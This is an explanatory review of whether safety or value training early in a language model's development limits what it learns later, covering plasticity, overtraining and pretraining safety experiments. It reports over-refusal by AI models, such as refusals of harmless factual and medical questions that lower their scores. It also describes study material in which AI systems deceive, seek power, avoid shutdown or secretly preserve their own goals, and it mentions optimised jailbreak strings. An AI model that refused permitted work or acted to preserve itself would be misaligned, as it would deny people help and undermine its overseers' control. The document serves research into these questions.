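# Do values trained early into a language model restrict what it can learn later?

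## The question and the experiment that would answer it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. Developers train it in stages, and in some of them they teach it to refuse harmful requests or to favour honest action. A disposition the model acquires this way is a value constraint. The model usually goes on to learn mathematics, programming or how to use software tools. The question is whether the value constraint makes this later learning slower, weaker or narrower.

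Most developers build skills first and add values afterwards. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) attributes this order to the way the field happened to develop. The essay calls for training text that commits a model to values "from the first training token onward", so that skills and values become hard to separate. Developers who follow this advice need to know whether those early values limit what the model can learn later. The question also arises under the usual order, because training in reasoning often comes after the first safety data.

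### How a model is made, and where values can enter

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and the checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. The sizes in this table come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and are for the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before it answers.

| Stage | Size in Olmo 3 | How safety data can enter |
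|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | Rewriting, tagging or removal of harmful text; added documents about well-behaved AI |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The same, in a smaller and more selective mix |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.27 million examples | Harmful requests with refusals; about 4% of Olmo 3's examples come from safety datasets |
| Preference optimisation | 200,000 pairs of answers | Pairs in which the safer answer wins; about 6% in Olmo 3 |
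| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 105,000 prompts | Rewards for safe answers; Olmo 3 has no safety category here |

Pretraining starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as "knowledge without behavior". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats a base model as generally unfit for practical use until further training adapts it. Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on better data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition, and in practice midtraining is not sharply separated from later training. For example, Ettinger and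 colleagues include instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict how people rank answers, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers, so RL can reward correct ones. An aligned model is one whose post-training included safety data.

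The familiar form of safety data in post-training is harmful requests paired with refusals, but pretraining allows more options. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used passages rewritten to explain why their content is dangerous, request-and-refusal pairs made from the worst passages, and a warning marker scattered at random through harmful text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, left the ordinary text unchanged and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens in pretraining and midtraining, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Values can also shift during a training stage that has no safety data. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 65.3 after preference optimisation to 83.6 after the longest RL run, although the RL prompts covered only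 mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat.

### Four ways to lose points

Suppose two models receive the same chemistry training, and the one with earlier safety training scores lower on the chemistry test. The lower score has at least four possible explanations.

The safety stage may have erased an earlier skill or behaviour. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens when later training overwrites what a model learned before. A model that could balance equations before its safety training and cannot afterwards has forgotten how, but this doesn't show how fast it would relearn. Developers guard against forgetting by mixing old training material into the new. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and kept several thousand English examples in the data for this purpose.

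The network may instead have become a worse learner. Plasticity is a network's ability to improve on new data within a fixed amount of training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) distinguish plasticity loss, which concerns new information, from forgetting, which concerns old information. They measured plasticity by copying a model at intervals, training each copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language absent from the main training, recording how quickly its prediction error fell, and then discarding it. The model's current score can't replace this test, because *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that performance at the end of pretraining does not fully predict performance after fine-tuning.

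A third possibility is that the model could answer correctly but refuses. When the request is harmless, this is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary computing question that contains alarming words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes such refusals as a side effect of stronger safety training and cites two tests made up of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench. On an ordinary test, a refusal usually scores zero, just as not knowing the answer does. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on factual questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On one group of questions, the newer model refused 85% of the time and the older one 15%. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to refusal policy, though according to the paper, nobody can directly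 measure whether Sonnet 4 still holds the facts.

Finally, the model may never have seen the material. Tice and colleagues trained one model on text without most discussion of AI. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text to keep the total at 500 billion tokens. Such a model has less to build on when it is later trained on the missing subject, though its ability to learn may be intact.

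The term "safety tax", which researchers coined for reasoning models, conflates several of these. It means the drop in capability scores that follows safety training. Tice and colleagues use it for a drop of at most 4 points in the average score on seven standard tests, while *The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses it for cultural knowledge that safety training suppresses. In either sense, a safety tax describes the level of a score and doesn't show how much the model would gain from its next round of training.

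### Two copies of one model

To isolate the effect on learning, an experimenter would start from a single checkpoint and make two copies. One copy, the constrained model, goes through value training. The other, the control, goes through neutral training of the same length, on text that teaches neither the values nor the skill. Both copies then receive identical skill training, with the same examples in the same order for the same number of steps. The experimenter tests each copy just before the skill training and again just after it, and computes:

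difference in gain = (constrained score after − constrained score before) − (control score after − control score before)

A negative result means that the constrained model learned less. The following numbers are invented.

| | Before skill training | After skill training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Constrained | 38 | 57 | 19 |

The difference in gain is 19 − 22 = −3. The final scores differ by 5 points, but 2 of those points were there before the skill training began, so only 3 are lost learning. Someone who looked only at the final scores might blame all 5 on impaired learning. In general, the final gap equals the starting gap plus the difference in gain.

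Testing each copy twice can reveal weaker learning but not slower learning. A constrained model might also reach 62 but take twice as many steps, and the experimenter would see this only by testing at several points during training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues account for speed by computing the area under the curve of prediction error during their Vietnamese test, so an early improvement counts for more than a late one. To detect narrower learning, the experimenter would add tasks that are similar to the trained skill but outside its training data.

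Experimenters are most tempted to leave out the neutral stage, since it takes as much training as the value stage and produces nothing useful. Without it, they can't separate the effect of the values' content from the effect of more training. Ettinger and colleagues saw the effect of more training while developing Olmo 3. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten tests and gave it further SFT on answers from a stronger model. All ten scores fell, and the average dropped to 64.5. Only about 6% of the prompts in that collection came from safety datasets. If the extra answers had been refusals, experimenters without a control would have attributed the drop of nearly 6 points to safety training. The same mistake is possible when measuring later learning, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that in small models, long training on an unchanging mixture of languages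 also eventually lowers plasticity.

The neutral stage has to match the value stage in training method as well as length. When Ettinger and colleagues used the same answers for preference optimisation, pairing each with a worse answer from a much smaller model, the average rose to 72.9. The two stages should also use text of similar quality. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models given safety data earlier also saw more of the synthetic text, and they credit that text's quality for some gains in capability. If the value stage used well-written prose and the neutral stage used ordinary web pages, the difference in quality could hide a real restriction.

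### What can distort the result

When models score near the top of a test, there is almost no room for one to show that it learned more than another. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 94% and 96% for three models on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. This ceiling can even reverse the sign of a difference in gain. If a control goes from 90 to 96 and a constrained model goes from 80 to 95 (invented numbers again), the formula gives +9 in favour of the constrained model, but the control may only have run out of questions to get right. A test on which both copies start and finish in the middle of the range avoids this.

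Counting refusals as errors can substantially lower a model's test score. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Of its 258 misses, 215 were on questions that all three other models got right. The refusals appear to come from a separate safeguard that blocks the model's output, so they may not reflect trained values at all, but they affect the score the same way in either case. Evaluators also disagree about how to score refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for the model, one that included answers from an older model standing in for it and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

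The worst case for the ideal experiment is a refusal rate that changes during the skill training. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning, meaning later training on harmless data such as mathematics problems, steadily weakens safety behaviour. If it also reduces needless refusals, a constrained model will gain points because it has begun to answer, and those points will hide lost learning. Reporting scores with and without the refused questions helps only partly, because the answered questions are not a random sample and the label "refusal" is unreliable. In *The Alignment Veto*, people checked 500 responses that an automatic judge had marked as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer.

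Chance also affects the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting parameters and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculate that, with this much noise, an experimenter would need about 11 runs per arm to reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. By the same formula, detecting the 3-point loss in the invented example would take about 45 runs of each copy. They measured the noise on one Greek reasoning test, and other tests are steadier, but few studies of value training have enough computing for even a quarter of that number. Each model in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments took roughly 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that repeated training with different seeds takes too much computing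 for large models. It proposes estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less computing but misses part of the variation. Testing adds more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the scores of finished models on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points with the seed used in the evaluation. One of those tests has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer raises the score by about 3 points.

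### Why a restriction might or might not appear

There are several reasons to expect values trained early to restrict later learning. Sam and colleagues describe the worry that safety data introduced very early could constrain a network before it has learned the basic structure of language. RL also "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* puts it, so if a model's values made it avoid certain kinds of attempt, RL would have nothing to reward there, however long training ran. There is also evidence that early training has lasting effects. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which language models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining. That finding is about behaviour, and doesn't by itself show that a skill such as algebra would meet the same resistance.

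The argument that early values do not restrict later learning is that models get little value training and later training easily undoes it. Safety data makes up a few per cent of the examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning and about 1% of the tokens in the Tice experiments, so most of what shapes the network is the same with or without it. *GR-SAP* found across several aligned models that later training on mathematics typically weakens safety behaviour. Mixing safety data into the skill training to prevent this lowered accuracy on the new task by less than 1% in most combinations of model and task. Values that are so easily weakened by new training seem unlikely to restrict it much. The argument is weaker for values taught in pretraining, because they are put there to make them harder to remove, and a method that achieves this might also make the network harder to change in other ways.

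## Studies of networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network can get worse at learning the longer it trains. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trace this finding to work published in 2000, and most research since then has used small networks or artificial tasks. If ordinary training can reduce a network's ability to learn, value training might too, simply because it is more training.

The experiments below varied how long a network trained, the order of its training data, or the settings of the training algorithm, but none varied a model's values. Their results can show whether earlier training of any kind reduces later learning, how much training that takes, and how large the loss is, but not whether training on a refusal has any effect on a network that training on a recipe of the same length would not.

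### Warm starts and critical periods

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training set as well as networks that started from random parameters, but they were less accurate on new images. Shrinking the parameters and adding a little noise before the second stage largely removed the gap.

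Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network first on blurred images and then on sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the network never caught up with one trained on sharp images throughout. Turning the images upside down during the same early phase did no lasting harm, plausibly because blur removes the fine detail a network needs to build its first layers, while an upside-down image still contains it. If language models behave similarly, early value data would do lasting damage only by crowding out something basic, which seems unlikely when value data makes up 1% of the tokens.

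Dohare and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the subject with *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in Nature. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy reached 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a simple linear model. They measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks can't explain the drop. Continually resetting a few of the least active units preserved the network's ability to learn.

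### A plasticity test for language models

To run a comparable experiment with natural text, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (June 2026) trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters. These counts exclude the table that holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which makes up about nine tenths of the smallest model. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. Training continued for up to 48 of these 40-billion-token cycles.

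After each cycle came the Vietnamese test on a copy of the model. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, so the model would have to learn most of it afresh. About a hundred times during the test, they measured the copy's loss, meaning its prediction error, on Vietnamese text that it had not trained on. For cycle k, they report how far the area under the loss curve (AUC) had changed since the first cycle:

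change in AUC (%) = 100 × (AUC after cycle k − AUC after cycle 1) / AUC after cycle 1

If the area was 2.80 after the first cycle and 2.87 after the tenth (invented numbers), the change is +2.5%, and the model has become slower at learning Vietnamese. A negative change means faster learning. The experimenters also reset the optimiser, the part of the training algorithm that keeps a running record of recent adjustments, at the start of every task. Any decline must therefore come from the model's parameters rather than an out-of-date record.

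Every model eventually declined, but the larger ones improved first, because practice in eight languages helps with a ninth. The area shrank by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest one. The experimenters located the turning point more precisely by adding tests within the cycles, smoothing the results and taking the lowest point of each curve. The last two columns of this table are derived from their figures.

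| Parameters | Task at which decline began | Tokens by then | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

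They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the turning point from model size:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of the task at which decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making models larger delays the decline with diminishing returns. The evidence for this is weaker than the four decimal places suggest, because the fit rests on eight models and the exponent has a standard error of about 0.10. An exponent of 1, at which T would grow in proportion to P, is within two standard errors.

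Extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested, the law predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model after about 9 trillion. Pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 stopped at 5.9 trillion. If the law holds at that scale, developers of small models are already training close to the point where decline begins, but most haven't necessarily passed it.

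Real pretraining doesn't switch language every 5 billion tokens, so the experimenters also trained their three smallest models on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages. Their ability to learn declined too, though more slowly for the 27-million-parameter model. It took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Abrupt changes in the data seem to speed up the decline but not to be necessary for it.

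The effect is also small compared with other influences on the same measurement. For the 12-million-parameter model, the area was about 2% larger when the last language before the test was Japanese rather than English. A value stage and its neutral counterpart should therefore also be about equally similar to the later skill. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in similarity could be mistaken for a loss of plasticity.

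The experimenters also looked inside the models for a cause. They measured the average size of the parameters and counted dormant units, whose activity is at most 1% of the average for their layer. Attention heads determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the experimenters counted those that spread their attention almost evenly over the text and those that fixed it on very few tokens. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant. But no measure consistently tracked the ability to learn. The 12-million-parameter model had the worst decline of the three they examined most closely, yet its share of dormant units did not grow after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average parameter size fell for twelve cycles while learning got worse. So nobody can yet tell whether a value-trained model has lost plasticity by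 inspecting it alone.

### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

The Vietnamese test measures prediction error, but developers care more about how good a model is after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using OLMo-1B, an older and smaller model from the Allen Institute. The institute had published checkpoints from many points in the model's pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned several of them on the same instructions and answers, choosing for each the learning rate (the size of the training algorithm's steps) that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

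Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always made the model better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, in which another AI model judges how well a model responds to instructions. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues named this catastrophic overtraining.

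They explain it by progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a change of a given size to its parameters harms its performance. To show this without the complications of fine-tuning, they pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to every parameter and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. They scaled the noise in each layer to the initial size of that layer's parameters, so it was equally strong for every checkpoint.

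The same noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Suppose it raises the perplexity of an early checkpoint from 30 to 33, a middle one from 25 to 30 and a late one from 23 to 32 (these numbers are again invented). The late checkpoint is the best before the noise, but the middle one is the best after it. With stronger noise, the turning point comes earlier.

A simplified mathematical case shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network that learns features of the data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the network's error by σ². But the feature also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise. The net change is:

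change in error ≈ (2dγ² − σ) × σ

The change is negative, and so an improvement, when σ > 2dγ². Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, and learning any of them makes the disturbed network worse overall.

Fine-tuning changes parameters less randomly than noise does, but it produced the same pattern when the learning rate was fixed. A lower learning rate limits the damage by keeping the changes small, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task well. The experimenters therefore tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint of a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks. Models with very long pretraining still ended up worse at the new task in two of the six cases, and worse at predicting ordinary web text in four.

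The effect also depends on size and task. It did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. When the experimenters trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its scores on image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, although some of its other skills suffered.

### Rigid or fragile

Researchers disagree about whether overtraining is a loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as one, and point out that their scaling law roughly fits the results, predicting decline in a 1-billion-parameter model after 1.8 trillion tokens and none yet in a 7-billion-parameter model at 3 trillion. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, instead describe overtrained models as more plastic, quicker both to learn new features and to lose old ones.

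The results on the six tasks and on images suggest that the second view explains most of the damage, since long pretraining more often made models forget than it made them worse at the new task. The lower AlpacaEval scores are harder to classify. Answering instructions was the new task, so the models may have learned less from the same examples, but fine-tuning may instead have damaged knowledge that good answers depend on. For the question of early values, a rigid network is a greater concern than a fragile one, because rigidity would limit what the model can learn, while developers can often protect a fragile network by changing how they train it.

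Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility mainly to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, as developers usually do. This lets the model settle into a sharper solution, one where small changes to the parameters raise the error steeply. In two models whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and cut it only at the end, sharpness stayed flat until the cut and then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not examine how well the models performed on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

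The falling learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the growth in sensitivity. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones had lower learning rates as well as more tokens. But in their small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over the course of every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Longer runs do spend more steps at low rates, so the learning rate may still explain some of the growth. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues held the rate constant after a short warm-up in each task and found that learning still slowed, though they didn't measure sensitivity.

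The decline in OLMo-1B itself has held up. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned its checkpoints again on two instruction datasets and also found that longer pretraining led to worse results. They then tried a gentler start. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model switches at once from predicting general text to imitating answers. Patil and colleagues blended the two objectives:

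blended loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first part of fine-tuning. With this gradual switch, longer pretraining did no harm, and on one dataset the last checkpoint gave the best result. Mixing a constant share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also helped. The late checkpoints could evidently still learn, and much of their apparent loss of learning ability came from the abrupt switch. The same could be true of a value-trained model. If it learned a new skill poorly after an abrupt switch, an experimenter would have to try a gradual switch before concluding that its values had permanently restricted what it could learn.

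*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make the outcome of fine-tuning OLMo models on mathematics problems more sensitive to tiny disturbances during training. This sensitivity concerns how far two nearly identical runs drift apart, not how well either one learns.

Training settings unrelated to the content of the data can also change how well a model learns later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* examines one of them, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The usual strength is 0.1. In a 1-billion-parameter model with 140 tokens of pretraining per parameter, this value gave the lowest prediction error at the end of pretraining, but a strength of 0.3 gave better scores after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. So two models trained on the same text can differ in how much they gain from fine-tuning. If the models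 came from different developers and only one had early value training, it would be hard to tell whether the values or the settings caused the difference.

### Values as the later task

One of the datasets on which OLMo-1B did worse after long pretraining was Anthropic-HH, a collection of paired answers in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful one. Springer and colleagues trained the model to imitate about 180,000 of the preferred answers. This is close to value training, and it worked less well after long training in general capabilities. If the result carries over to values, it is a reason to introduce them early, before the model becomes difficult to adjust.

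That is an inference, because AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and the experimenters did not measure whether the model had become less harmful. The weight decay experiments provide more direct evidence because they included fine-tuning on a safety dataset, with a separate model scoring how harmful the answers were. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that stronger weight decay in pretraining improved results on this task, as it did on the others. How easily a model takes on values therefore seems to depend partly on how it was pretrained, just as its ability to learn other things does.

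### Is safety training long enough to matter?

The 83-million-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens, or seven cycles, before the end-of-cycle tests showed a decline. Finer tests put the turning point slightly earlier, at 270 billion. A whole SFT stage may use about 4 billion tokens, which is roughly a seventieth of that and less than the amount used for one language in one cycle. Even the smallest model, with 5 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens before it began to decline. If 4% of the SFT data concerns safety, as in Olmo 3, and those examples are of average length, the safety data is only about 160 million tokens.

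SFT follows pretraining, so a model may already be near its turning point when safety training begins. But if decline depends only on the total amount of training, safety training at this stage is far too short to reduce plasticity noticeably. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a predicted turning point of 1.8 trillion tokens, another 4 billion tokens would add about 0.2%, and the curves bend gradually.

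But the length of training may matter less than how often it repeats the same examples. Models in the Vietnamese experiments were trained on a broad range of web text, whereas SFT often repeats a narrow set of examples. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same mathematics examples, one for 2 passes and the other for 32. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The first copy's average score rose from 9.1 to 17.0 and the second's from 10.0 to 14.9. The second gained 3.0 points less, partly because its outputs had become less varied. Liu and colleagues chose 32 passes as an extreme case, and none of the examples concerned values. Still, the result shows that a fine-tuning stage can weaken later learning if it repeats its material often enough. A developer who repeatedly trained a model on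 the same few thousand refusals could run into this problem long before reaching 270 billion tokens.

The turning points in the table may also overstate how much training a model can take before it starts to lose plasticity. They mark where the harm from further training began to outweigh the benefit, so plasticity may have started falling earlier, hidden by the benefit of knowing more languages. A short stage of value training would bring little such benefit for learning mathematics, so even a small harm might be visible. The largest model in those experiments also has less than a twentieth as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and nobody has tested whether the scaling law holds up to that size.

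The comparison of lengths hardly applies to values taught during pretraining. The value data is spread over the whole run, so a control trained on the same number of tokens shares any decline due to length. The effects of the data's content and timing still have to be measured. Timing may matter, since the blurred images did lasting harm when they came early, even though the network then trained on sharp ones for much longer. Testing whether early value data does anything similar to a language model requires models that train for the same length of time but receive the value data at different points.

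## Pretraining experiments that vary when safety data enters

Since January 2026, three research groups have published experiments on language models that differ mainly in when value data enters pretraining. Training each model takes thousands of GPU-hours, so the groups used small models (1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters) and trained each version only once. All three tested general skills and found that early value data reduced them slightly at most. They also later trained the models on harmless data, but reported only how this affected the models' values, not how well the models learned the new material.

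### Early work on values in pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining. The most successful was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer rates the training text and a marker labels each passage as good or bad. Giving the trained model the marker for good text then steers it towards similar text. Conditional training produced much better behaved models that were about as capable as ordinary ones, though removing badly rated text did better on a programming test. These models had only about 100 million parameters.

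Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed the rewritten passages, refusal pairs and warning markers that Sam and colleagues later used, and tested them on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers gave each passage of web text a harm score from 0 to 5, and the treatment depended on the score:

- **Rephrasing.** Passages with scores from 1 to 3 kept their facts but gained context. For example, a language model turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
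- **Refusals and moral lessons.** Passages that scored 4 or 5 became request-and-refusal dialogues, which the researchers also turned into articles in the style of educational websites.
- **Warning tags.** The marker appeared at a rate of 5% of a harmful passage's length and never in safe text, so the model could learn to associate it with harm.

On nine standard tests, the model trained on raw web text averaged 42.8%, and the model trained on safe text, rephrased passages, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9%. The interventions also made safety more durable. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the raw-text model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the second model with 20.0%. Adding warning tags in pretraining lowered its rate to about 8%.

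Maini and colleagues applied their interventions from the first token onward, so they couldn't tell whether an early start was necessary or whether it had drawbacks that a later start would avoid.

### Starting after 0, 20 or 60% of training

Sam and colleagues kept the same data and model design but varied when the safety data entered training. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the safety data from the beginning. Two others started on web text with the harmful passages removed and switched to the safety data, one after 20% of its tokens and the other after 60%. The fourth, which served as the control, trained only on the cleaned text and so saw almost nothing harmful. None of the models trained on ordinary web text.

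The last column of this table is derived from their scores.

| Safety data begins after | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

The earliest start gave the highest average, but most of its lead comes from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Without that test, the best and worst models differ by only 0.8 points.

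Even the difference on TriviaQA may not reflect knowledge. Maini and colleagues had tested a nearly identical pair of models, which scored 33.3% with the interventions and 34.6% with safe text alone. These scores are several times higher than those in the table, so the two groups probably asked the questions differently. Sam and colleagues gave no example answers in the prompt, and a model that has seen many request-and-refusal dialogues may be more likely to answer a bare question with a short reply. Across the same seven tests, the interventions added 1.1 points in the newer experiment and only 0.1 in the older one.

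The models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, since the four models trained on the safety mixture for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with more safety data were not consistently safer, so quantity can't fully explain their safety results. This argument is weaker for capability, because the capability averages mostly rise with the amount of safety data.

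The results still count against a strong version of the worry, that early safety data disrupts the learning of basic language as blurred images disrupted early learning in image classifiers. If it did, the model that received safety data from the start (0%) should have done worst, and it did not. However, the quality of the synthetic text could have masked a small loss.

### The best start depends on how the model generates text

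Sam and colleagues measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. They generated answers in two ways. In ordinary top-k sampling, the model picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, here the top ten. The alternative, SafeBeam, uses the warning tags. It works on ten partial answers at once and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each partial answer by one token in several ways.
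2. It estimates how likely the warning tag is to come next after each extension, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.
3. It keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates and continues from there.

With ordinary sampling, models that started receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest after pretraining, and the model that never received any was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning, which also included safety examples. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. But when attackers optimised a string of characters to break each model, SafeBeam gave more protection to the models that started at 20% or 60% than to the one that started at 0%.

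The researchers suggest that very early safety data may compete with basic language learning and leave the model with shallow rules. They also suggest that SafeBeam needs an accurate link between the tag and harmful content, which improves when the model trains on the tags throughout. Their tests of the models' internal activity support the second idea, since a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had seen the tags from the start. They have not tested the first idea, which matters more for later learning.

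Under ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data early, starting at 0% or 20%, were slightly more compliant with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused these requests slightly more often, but more of the answers they gave were helpful. So over-refusal also depended partly on how the models generated their answers.

### Documents about AI, added throughout or near the end

Tice and colleagues varied when they added their synthetic documents about AI to training. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories. In one set the AI behaves well, and in another it deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down.

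Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained on 50 billion. Some were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of the documents, spread across both stages. Others were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, either during midtraining only or in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. All the models then went through the same SFT and preference optimisation.

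The researchers measured misalignment by describing a situation and asking the model to choose between two actions. In one example, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training, and its scores on capability tests after post-training. The average covers seven capability tests, three of which are also listed separately.

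| Added documents | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Capability average | ARC-Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 49% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 45% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| Good AI, midtraining | 6% | 24% | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
| Good AI, very end | 1% | 15% | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 46% | 80% | 54% | 37% |
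| Bad AI, midtraining | 67% | 45% | 48% | 84% | 58% | 36% |
| Bad AI, very end | 74% | 46% | 49% | 85% | 63% | 38% |

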